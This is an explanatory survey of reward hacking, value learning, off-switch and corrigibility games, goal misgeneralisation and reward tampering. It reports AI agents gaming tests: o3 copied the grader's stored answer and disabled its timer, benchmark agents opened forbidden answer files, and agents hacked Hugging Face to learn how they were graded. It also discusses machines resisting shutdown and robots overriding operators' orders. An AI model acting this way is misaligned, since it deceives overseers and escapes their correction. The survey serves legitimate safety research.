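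Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is allowed, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true objective does and those that give all policies the same value. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Randomising lets a machine adjust these frequencies slightly in many directions, and unless the proxy is one of these two kinds, some adjustment will raise the proxy and lower the true reward. The problem remains if the machine is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, but restricting it to a finite list of policies allows some useful unhackable proxies.

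Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a disagreement of any size, even over policies that no optimiser would find. For example, a penalty of 15 points for stranding is a hackable proxy for the true penalty of 20, but the best policy is the same under both, so a perfect optimiser would lose nothing. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every policy, but it doesn't show that most proxies cause harm.

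### Early experiments

In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Single examples like this show that reward hacking happens, but they don't show when to expect it.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested it more systematically. They wrote nine faulty objectives for four simulations: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. Some objectives gave a consideration the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area. They then trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as the smallest.

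The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a certain network size. In one traffic simulation, the intended objective was short journeys, but the stated objective was a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slightly slowed the other cars. Larger networks stopped their car on the slip road, which let the other cars drive faster but meant that the stopped car never finished its journey.

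In one version of Riverraid, larger networks scored better on both objectives, so greater capability was not always harmful. But the abrupt changes mean a developer can't safely extrapolate from the good behaviour of smaller systems.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers, then optimised answers against a smaller model and scored them with the large one.

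The true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When the system generated n answers and picked the one with the highest score, the true gain followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new behaviour is from the original. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true gain peaks at 1.0 when the system picks the best of about 150 answers, and drops to 0.66 when it picks the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

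Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. Making the optimised language model larger did not increase the damage, whereas larger networks did in Pan and colleagues' study. One possible explanation is that Gao's larger model only wrote better answers to the same prompts, while Pan's networks discovered new ways to act. The stand-in for human judgment was another neural network of the same family, so human preferences could give different curves.

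*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to fool them. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the pairs on average, and the largest model did worse than several smaller ones.

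### Reward hacking by language models

The agent controlling the boat in CoastRunners had no information about the purpose of a race. Some language models also hack their objectives, even though they can usually identify what people want.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, an OpenAI model, on programming and AI research tasks. In one, o3 had to write a fast program, and instead it searched the computer's memory for the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. It also disabled the mechanism that measured its running time. (Altering the scoring process like this comes close to tampering with the reward signal, a separate problem for machines that keep learning.)

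METR found that o3 engaged in reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set, where it could read the scoring code. On one task, it did so in every run. When METR showed o3 its plan to copy the answer and asked whether this matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. Telling it beforehand not to cheat made almost no difference on the task METR tested.

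Newer measurements show large differences between models. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, gave nine agents hard tasks along with an opportunity to cheat. In one task, the agent had to work out where a photograph was taken from visual clues, and the image's metadata pointed to a file with the answer. Noticing the file didn't count as cheating, but trying to read or use it did. Overall scores ranged from 11% to 78%, and single models also varied widely across kinds of work:

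| Model | Mathematical research | Routine computation | Office work | Software | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 43% | 100% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 100% | 55% | 0% | 47% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 55% | 15% | 78% |

These tests are designed to tempt models to cheat, so the rates don't measure how often they cheat in everyday use. In some tasks, the agent also has to infer that a file is off limits. But misunderstanding can't explain every case. After seven failed attempts to design a protein, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened them in its next step.

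On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer opportunities to cheat than three newer models and took fewer of those they found. This fits the idea that more capable systems cheat more, but training matters too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes two related DeepSeek models, one of which had extra reinforcement learning. That model exploited flaws in 13.9% of tests, compared with 0.6% for the other. The survey warns against inferring a general effect of size from such comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the newest models in CheatBench, yet it had the lowest rate of cheating.

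The newest results are better for some developers. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) reported rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the same 25 test scenarios, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even at 0.8% per opportunity, an agent that meets 100 independent opportunities has a 55% chance of taking at least one.

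Training that rewards hacking may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Phan and colleagues cite an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which researchers trained agents in deliberately vulnerable environments. In later simulations, the agents attacked other organisations' systems to get higher rewards. The study shows that this can happen, but the researchers set out to produce such a model, so ordinary training may not have the same effect.

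### Staying close to known behaviour

If strong optimisation causes the harm, designers can limit how far the machine departs from behaviour known to be acceptable. A common method is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence of the current policy from the original one.

Suppose the delivery robot's existing policy delivers at Low on one visit in ten, and the designer lets the new policy at most double that rate. The true value at Low then falls from 41.2 to 40.2. Without the limit, it would fall to 29.1. The limit reduces the damage but doesn't correct the objective, and it would slow down a useful change just as much.

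*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimisation that produces a policy with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. Under this definition, a robot that used to recharge at Low and now delivers there is reward hacking. A robot that used to stay on its dock and now delivers constantly is not, because even constant delivery has a higher true reward than staying docked.

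In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked no better than stopping the optimisation early. At any distance from the original policy, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also point out that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while hardly affecting the KL divergence. Developers still have to decide how far the policy should move from the original, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier studies often don't address how much movement a given set of preference data can support.

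A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation. It starts with a *base distribution*, such as the plans a careful human operator might choose, and ranks those plans by the stated objective. It then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of always taking the best. *Embedded Agency* explains that this helps because typical plans tend to avoid extremal failures, and optimising too hard leads away from typical plans.

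A quantiliser that picks from the top fraction q of plans makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected amount of any harm is also at most 1/q times as large. If one plan in a million is disastrous, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% chooses a disastrous plan at most once in 10,000 times. This limit holds even if nobody has thought of that kind of disaster.

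In the delivery robot example, the protection depends heavily on q. If the base policy delivers at Low on one visit in ten, 3% of visits end in a stranding. A quantiliser that picks from the top half delivers on 20% of visits, and 6% end in a stranding. One that picks from the top tenth always delivers, so 30% of visits end in a stranding and all the protection is lost.

The guarantee also weakens if the robot chooses again at every step. With q at 0.5, a harmful sequence of ten actions could become up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely. Choosing once from complete plans keeps the factor at 2, but a robot that never replans responds badly to surprises. A quantiliser also can't find an excellent plan that isn't in the base distribution.

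### Aiming for enough instead of the most

An *aspiration-based* agent tries to reach a target level of reward and doesn't try to exceed it. It therefore has no reason to search for extreme plans once an ordinary one is good enough.

If the delivery robot's target from Low is 42.1 on the faulty objective, it can meet the target by delivering at High and recharging at Low, which is also the best policy under the intended objective. But it could also meet the target by always delivering at Low and recharging a full battery on about five in six visits to High. The stated value of that policy would also be 42.1, but its true value would be 13.4, less than half of what the maximising robot achieves.

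A modest target removes the pressure towards extremes but doesn't determine which acceptable plan the robot chooses. Designers need a second rule for that, such as preferring the plan closest to known behaviour. They also have to set the target sensibly, because a target of 76.4 would force the robot to deliver every time, just as a maximiser would.

### Penalising side effects

A designer who can't list everything that matters can penalise the machine for changing anything the objective doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in an ideal case. If the machine keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly constant, and the objective values the mentioned attributes correctly, any gain on the stated objective is a real gain.

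In their recommendation example, however, the rule would prevent all progress. Revenue and engagement start at 3, and diversity and well-being already use the remaining resources. If diversity and well-being can't change, the total stays at 18.8 and never reaches 20.

It is also hard to measure side effects without knowing what matters. A penalty on every change to the building would count the delivery itself, because it moves a parcel. One proposal is to penalise differences from what would have happened if the machine had never existed. This could count the employee's trip to rescue the delivery robot, which the designer forgot to include in the objective. The penalty would make recharging worthwhile if it exceeded 14.5 points per stranding, but it could also count useful effects, such as an employee no longer having to carry parcels.

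### Repeated testing and correction

A designer doesn't have to get the objective right the first time. A robot that always delivers causes some inconvenience, but it gets stranded so often that the building manager will notice quickly. The correction doesn't have to be exact either, since any penalty above 14.5 points produces the best policy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this approach theoretical support. In their model, people regularly review the state of the world and update the objective to include the attributes where a small improvement currently matters most. In the recommendation example, these are initially revenue and engagement. If the designers stop the system when all four attributes reach 5, they get the maximum of 20. Without that stop, the same incomplete objective would have led to 14.1.

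The proof requires that the system changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it, doesn't waste resources, and doesn't interfere with the updates. People must also be able to judge which attributes matter most. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a related guarantee for a method that corrects a proxy using feedback. The best policy under the repaired reward does at least as well as a reference policy.

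*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) also provides practical evidence, from successful runs on a set of software problems. The share of solved problems where a model had deliberately exploited a flaw rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models it rose from 2% to 68%, then fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra. The test conditions weren't identical, and the newest models also solved fewer of the exploitable problems, though that accounts for only about 7 percentage points of Anthropic's decline. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks.

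But success on one kind of task may not carry over to others. GPT-6 Astra didn't cheat on software in CheatBench either, yet it cheated in every test of routine computation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found, across 21 games, that a model's rate of hacking in one setting didn't predict its rate in another. The program that connects a model to its tools also matters. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate in CheatBench rose from 42% to 97% when the researchers replaced its developer's program with a general one.

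Corrections can also be too narrow. Luo and colleagues blocked the route an agent had used to find a hidden solution, then found that the solution was still available by another route. They now repeat the old exploit after each repair and then run fresh attempts. In their three case studies, no attempt they evaluated got past the final repairs.

Another danger, according to METR, is that punishing the hacks a monitor detects rewards the ones it misses, so training may produce subtler cheating instead of honest work. A fall in detected hacking is therefore better evidence that cheating has declined if someone has also looked for new kinds of hacks. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them.

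Testing is weakest for rare failures. If a robot completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, a failure rate of 0.3% is still plausible. At 100 deliveries a day, that would mean about one failure every three days. If the failures are strandings, the manager could correct the objective after the first few. If a single failure could kill someone, that correction would come too late, so the designer would need to limit what the robot can do before running the first trial.

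## Learning the objective from human choices

The delivery robot's manager may not be able to say whether the penalty for a stranding should be 14 points or 20. But she can operate the robot by remote control, compare two days' work, or stop a trip she doesn't like. Engineers can have the robot infer the numbers from those choices. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that machines should learn human values statistically because people can't adequately describe them as a set of rules.

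Researchers have developed four main methods:

| Method | Data | Assumption about the person | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded behaviour | She mostly acts well by her own standards | A reward function that explains the behaviour |
| Preference learning | Comparisons between outcomes | She usually picks the outcome she values more | A reward model that scores new outcomes |
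| Inverse reward design | A stated reward, and the environment she wrote it for | Her reward works well in that environment | A probability for each possible intended reward |
| Assistance games | Whatever she does while working with the machine | She knows her objective and acts on it | A policy for helping her while still unsure of it |

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds good behaviour, while *inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a person's behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it. Early versions of the inverse method assumed that the person acts perfectly, but people make mistakes, and the same behaviour can be perfect under many different rewards.

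Many later versions assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. Suppose the manager operates the robot on ten occasions when its battery is Low, and recharges on eight of them. The engineers know what parcels and recharges are worth and want to find the cost of a stranding, C. The *logistic choice model* gives the probability that she recharges as

P(recharge) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kD))

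Here D is how much more recharging is worth than delivering, and k is her *sensitivity* to value. She chooses at random if k is 0 and almost always picks the better option if k is very large. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such a person "noisily rational" in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017).

If the probability of choosing to recharge is 0.8, kD is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or 1.39. With k = 1, recharging is therefore worth 1.39 points more than delivering. The Bellman equation for the robot gives D = 0.3C − 4.35, so the implied penalty for a stranding, C, is 19.1. The true penalty is 20, at which the manager would recharge 84% of the time. Eight out of ten is about as close to that rate as ten choices can get.

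If she had recharged seven or nine times, the estimate would have been 17.3 or 21.8. A thousand choices would reduce this sampling error to a few tenths of a point, but they wouldn't show whether k is really 1.

### Telling values from mistakes

The same ten choices imply different costs under different assumptions about the manager:

| Assumption about the manager | Implied cost of a stranding | Best action at Low |
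|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 1 | 19.1 | Recharge |
| Half as sensitive | 23.8 | Recharge |
| Twice as sensitive | 16.8 | Recharge |
| Sensitivity of 1, but thinks the chance of stranding is 0.4 | 13.1 | Deliver |
| Usually picks the option she values less | 11.4 | Deliver |

All five rows fit the record equally well. The first three lead to the same choice now, but could lead to different ones if the chance of stranding changed. If a new battery lowered that chance to 0.22, for example, the robot should deliver with a stranding penalty of 19.1 but recharge with a penalty of 23.8.

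Engineers can estimate sensitivity by watching the manager in varied situations. If she recharges half the time when the chance of stranding is 0.234, the two options must be worth the same to her, so the cost is 20 whatever her sensitivity.

False beliefs are harder to detect. If the manager thinks the chance of stranding is 0.4 when it is actually 0.3, her choices imply a cost of only 13.1. A robot that knows the true chance should deliver at Low, the opposite of what she usually does. This helps her if she is mistaken about the battery, but harms her if she dislikes strandings more than the robot has inferred.

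Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, the process, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who can already predict everything the person will do.

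When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that she gets a reward for doing exactly what she does. Reversing the signs in a sensible explanation, so that she hates what she seems to want and always fails to avoid it, barely changes its simplicity.

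They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. They conclude that engineers must add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, because behaviour alone can't supply them. People routinely make such assumptions about each other and often agree, so the theorem doesn't make the inference hopeless.

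Assuming that people are noisily rational can give a badly wrong picture of how they behave. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) recorded people building houses from a blueprint in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. They trained a simulated builder to be noisily rational. After three minutes, it had finished 79% of the house on average, while people had finished 25%. It also predicted people's individual actions poorly. Networks that imitated the recordings predicted actions much better but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning came close to people in both building speed and individual actions.

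### Preference learning

In *preference learning*, the person compares outcomes and doesn't have to produce them herself. The usual model is again logistic:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k[R(A) − R(B)]))

Suppose the unknown reward R adds 10 points for each parcel and subtracts C points for each stranding. The manager compares a day with five parcels and no strandings to a day with seven parcels and one stranding. Both days have the same number of recharges, so these don't affect the comparison. The first day scores 50 and the second 70 − C. If she picks each half the time, the scores are equal and C is 20. Engineers can choose informative pairs like this one, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning they often have to use whatever situations come up.

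For a language model, R is a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers. Training the language model to score well on R is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Laidlaw and colleagues describe RLHF as part of the dominant way to train general assistants.

The person can judge only what she sees. If the robot's daily report leaves out strandings, the manager will prefer the seven-parcel day, and the reward model will learn to ignore strandings. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that RLHF can therefore encourage deception, since an answer that fools the judge gets as much reward as a good one. RLHF also discourages clarifying questions, because people usually rate single responses and a question rarely looks as helpful as an answer.

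Reward models also make mistakes of their own, as the *HARVE* tests showed, and optimising hard against one can lower the true reward.

### Inverse reward design

A designer who writes down a reward is also making a choice, and the machine can treat that choice as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

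P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ e^(kG)

G is the intended reward a machine would collect in the test environment if it followed the stated reward, and k measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer left out the penalty for getting stranded and tested the robot only on a track where it couldn't get stranded. The robot would have behaved the same way there whatever the penalty, so the omission is no evidence that strandings are harmless. If she had tested it in the real building, it would have delivered constantly and often got stranded. Keeping the reward unchanged after seeing that would suggest that she would set the penalty below 14.5.

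The robot still has to decide how to act on its uncertainty. If it treats all costs from 0 to 20 as equally likely and plans with the average, 10, it delivers at Low, just as a robot with a fixed cost of 10 would. A cautious robot that plans for the highest of these costs, 20, recharges instead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the cautious approach in a simulated landscape of dirt, grass and targets. The designer's reward didn't account for lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate signal for each type of ground. It also did well with raw sensor readings and no signal for lava. It did much worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for a target.

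A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold. The researchers suggest having it ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead. The robot also needs a range of candidate rewards that includes something close to the intended one, and designers can choose that range badly too.

### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sums up the idea in three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its main source of information about them is human behaviour.

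Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons to go beyond inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that copies the reward of a person who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself, when it should bring her some. Second, people can deliberately teach the robot instead of acting as if nobody were watching.

In one example, a person makes two items, and a robot that has watched her then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a robot that infers she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

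Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan over everything it might learn about the objective. Earlier experiments used around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant that can't see the blueprint helps someone build a house. Their system, AssistanceZero, predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and uses tree search to train its policy.

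AssistanceZero cut the number of building actions a simulated person needed from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house itself, while an assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 2.9%. Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest.

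This is good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated goal while helping with it. But every goal was a blueprint, and the system trained on thousands of simulated games where the correct blueprint was available afterwards, whereas nobody has such a record of people's real values. The researchers also didn't compare the system with full RLHF, and their proposal to train language models this way still has not been developed in detail.

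### When uncertainty makes a machine accept correction

A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when uncertainty about the objective removes that reason.

Suppose the delivery robot is considering a trip that may be worth 3 points or −2 to the manager, while staying put is worth 0. She knows which value is right. The robot can go without asking, stay put, or propose the trip and let her stop it. If both values are equally likely, going without asking is worth 0.5 on average. If she never makes mistakes, proposing the trip is worth 1.5 on average, because she stops it only when it is worth −2.

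If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh them against its own uncertainty:

| Robot's confidence that the trip is good | Value of going without asking | Value of asking if she never errs | It asks if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 80% | 2 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 95% | 2.75 | 2.85 | 3.4% |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational person, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. For a person who makes mistakes, they assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². It then does best to ask if

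σ² × S > |μ| × P(correction)

S is how steeply her chance of approving rises with the true value, averaged over the robot's belief. P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore defers when it is unsure and her decisions reflect what she wants. A robot shouldn't always offer an off switch. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

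Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then ask about trips that are obviously fine and be less useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same basic condition for a machine that learns from stated preferences. If the person's rationality is limited, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

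These results assume that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete files, and only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system. Only the machine knows which system its code was written for. Running old code yields 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Running new code yields 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, because it crashes the computer.

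If the machine always asks for approval, the person's best response is to approve only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the machine asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy is therefore to act without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational. Giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine ask less often.

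### Whether deference lasts

Every answer the manager gives makes the robot more confident, and the table shows that a confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes from her. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), researchers at MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, argued against the Berkeley group behind assistance games that a machine has no further reason to defer once it has learned all it expects to learn. A machine with foresight might resist being switched off even before that, so that it can finish learning and act on the result.

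In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot followed fewer orders as it learned, until it obeyed only the ones that were best for the person. The delivery robot, having inferred a cost of 19.1, would refuse the two deliveries in ten that the manager orders at Low.

One reply is that the robot is right to refuse. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. The objection is therefore strongest when the model is wrong, which is when people most need an off switch. In their simulations, robots whose models left out something the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, while robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more. This is a reason to give the machine too many possible objectives rather than too few.

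*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a small example of a machine whose reward function has a 10% chance of having the wrong sign because of a programming error. In half of those cases, the machine ignores a shutdown order and loses 50 points. The best possible result is a gain of 2, so the expected total is negative whatever the person does. Designing the machine to obey the order makes the expected total positive again, unless the machine can avoid the situations where the order works.

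*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes relying on strict priorities instead of uncertainty. Safety goals, such as keeping the off switch working, have separate rewards that rank above the task. Someone must still define a working switch correctly.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which reward function a person has but assume that she has one. If some of her values can't be compared, the machine may become confident about a trade-off she has never made.

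### Finding values inside a world model

A world model that predicts people well must contain a lot of information about them, including how they would act in situations nobody has recorded. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, would use this information to set the machine's objective:

1. Train a world model only to predict observations.
2. Find the part of it that represents a chosen person, the operator, and extract her policy.
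3. Infer which objectives would explain that policy.
4. Have the planner search for actions that score well on those objectives.

The third step gives more weight to simple objectives and to those the operator pursues well. The weight for pursuing an objective well is 1 divided by the share of randomly chosen policies that would do at least as well as hers. For example, suppose she delivers at High and recharges at Low. If a stranding costs 20, only her own policy, out of four possible ones, does that well, so the weight is 4. If strandings are free, always delivering is better and the weight is 2. If she wants the exact opposite of the first objective, all four policies do at least as well as hers and the weight is 1.

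Assuming that people are competent rules out the reversed explanation, which simplicity alone couldn't do. But a reward for doing exactly what she does would also get a weight of 4, so the method works only if that reward is more complicated than her real objective.

The second step is probably harder. The researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that engineers could work out which variables in a learned, unlabelled world model correspond to a person or her values, if any do. Those variables may change as the model keeps learning. He also suspects that machines compatible with inverse reinforcement learning would be much less capable than the brain-like systems he studies.

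The proposal itself raises some of these doubts. It tests the inference only on a tiny example with a few possible objectives and policies, and it leaves open how to identify the separate computations inside a neural network. A search for goal-directed systems might also pick out a chess program or a thermostat, which have simpler goals than a person and pursue them more reliably.

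## Keeping the objective in force while the system learns

After the delivery robot's engineers get the rewards right, the robot keeps learning. Its critic revises its estimates, its planner finds new actions, and its world model improves. Each kind of learning can cause the robot's behaviour to depart from the objective, even if nobody changes the rewards.

### Learning the wrong cue

A critic learns which features of a situation predict reward. If two features always occur together in training, the rewards can't show which one matters.

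Suppose the charging dock has a green light, and in training the robot could see it exactly when its battery was High. A simple critic starts from a base value of 42.1 and adds one weight when the battery is High and another when the light is visible. Any two weights that add up to 5.8 predict the values perfectly. If both weights start at zero, every correction changes them equally, and each ends up at 2.9.

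The engineers then move the robot to a building where the dock has no light. The critic now rates High only 2.9 points above Low. The robot recharges only when the gap is more than 3.17, so it delivers at Low and keeps getting stranded. Its rewards and world model are correct, and its critic made no errors by the end of training.

If the robot still receives rewards, it can recover. The true values under constant delivery are 7.1 points apart, so as the critic learns them, the gap between its estimates rises above 3.17 and the robot starts recharging again. A critic that stopped learning when the robot left the laboratory would keep the error.

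*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies failures in which a trained system stays capable in new surroundings but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking because the behaviour scores badly even on the stated objective.

Their main example was CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

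The researchers then showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the actor kept moving the character right in all 114 cases. A stored policy can therefore conflict with the estimates of the critic that trained it, so even a perfect critic doesn't guarantee the right behaviour.

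A system can also learn to pursue a step towards its goal as a goal in itself. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

### What has helped since CoinRun

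More varied training helps a lot. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze task, the agent kept using location as a cue until the goal was placed across quite a large area. Designers also have to know which cue to vary. This is easy with a coin but much harder with a camera image of an office.

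A success rate doesn't always show whether an agent is pursuing the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A second agent, ACE, kept learning in the test levels without any reward information. It turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck, which is better evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

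Another remedy is to let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that this consistently improved results in CoinRun. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that its internal state didn't represent the coin. If so, a coin in an unusual place wouldn't have made the situation seem unfamiliar to the agent.

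### When the robot can change its own score

Suppose the delivery robot reads its rewards from a counter, and its planner finds a command that makes the counter show 12 at every step. The displayed rewards are worth 12 ÷ 0.1 = 120, compared with 47.9 for doing its intended work from High. If a failed attempt wastes only one step, trying the command has the higher expected score once its chance of success passes about 6%.

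Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made a general version of this argument in 2011. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Hibbard summarises their reasoning in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent assigns probability P to such a box existing. Its expected reward per step is at least P if it uses the box and at most rP + (1 − P) if it doesn't, where r is the average reward from unaltered observations if the box exists. If r is 0.5, using the box has the higher expected reward once P exceeds two-thirds, and an agent that explores can become almost certain that the box exists.

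Ring and Orseau argued that agents seeking to reach a goal would use the box too, since they recognise the goal by their observations. Agents that seek to predict correctly would also use it. Hibbard explains in his later book that this is because the box can supply observations that are easier to predict than those from the world. Only an agent that seeks new knowledge would not consistently use the box. Hibbard notes that these arguments look formal but aren't complete proofs.

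*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls such behaviour *reward tampering* and distinguishes two kinds. The robot can change the program that computes its reward, for example by replacing the counter's software, or it can change the information that program receives, for example by holding a photograph of delivered parcels in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues thought at the time that most machines could not tamper seriously. Agents have since become far more capable of reaching the systems that score them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

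### Scoring the predicted world

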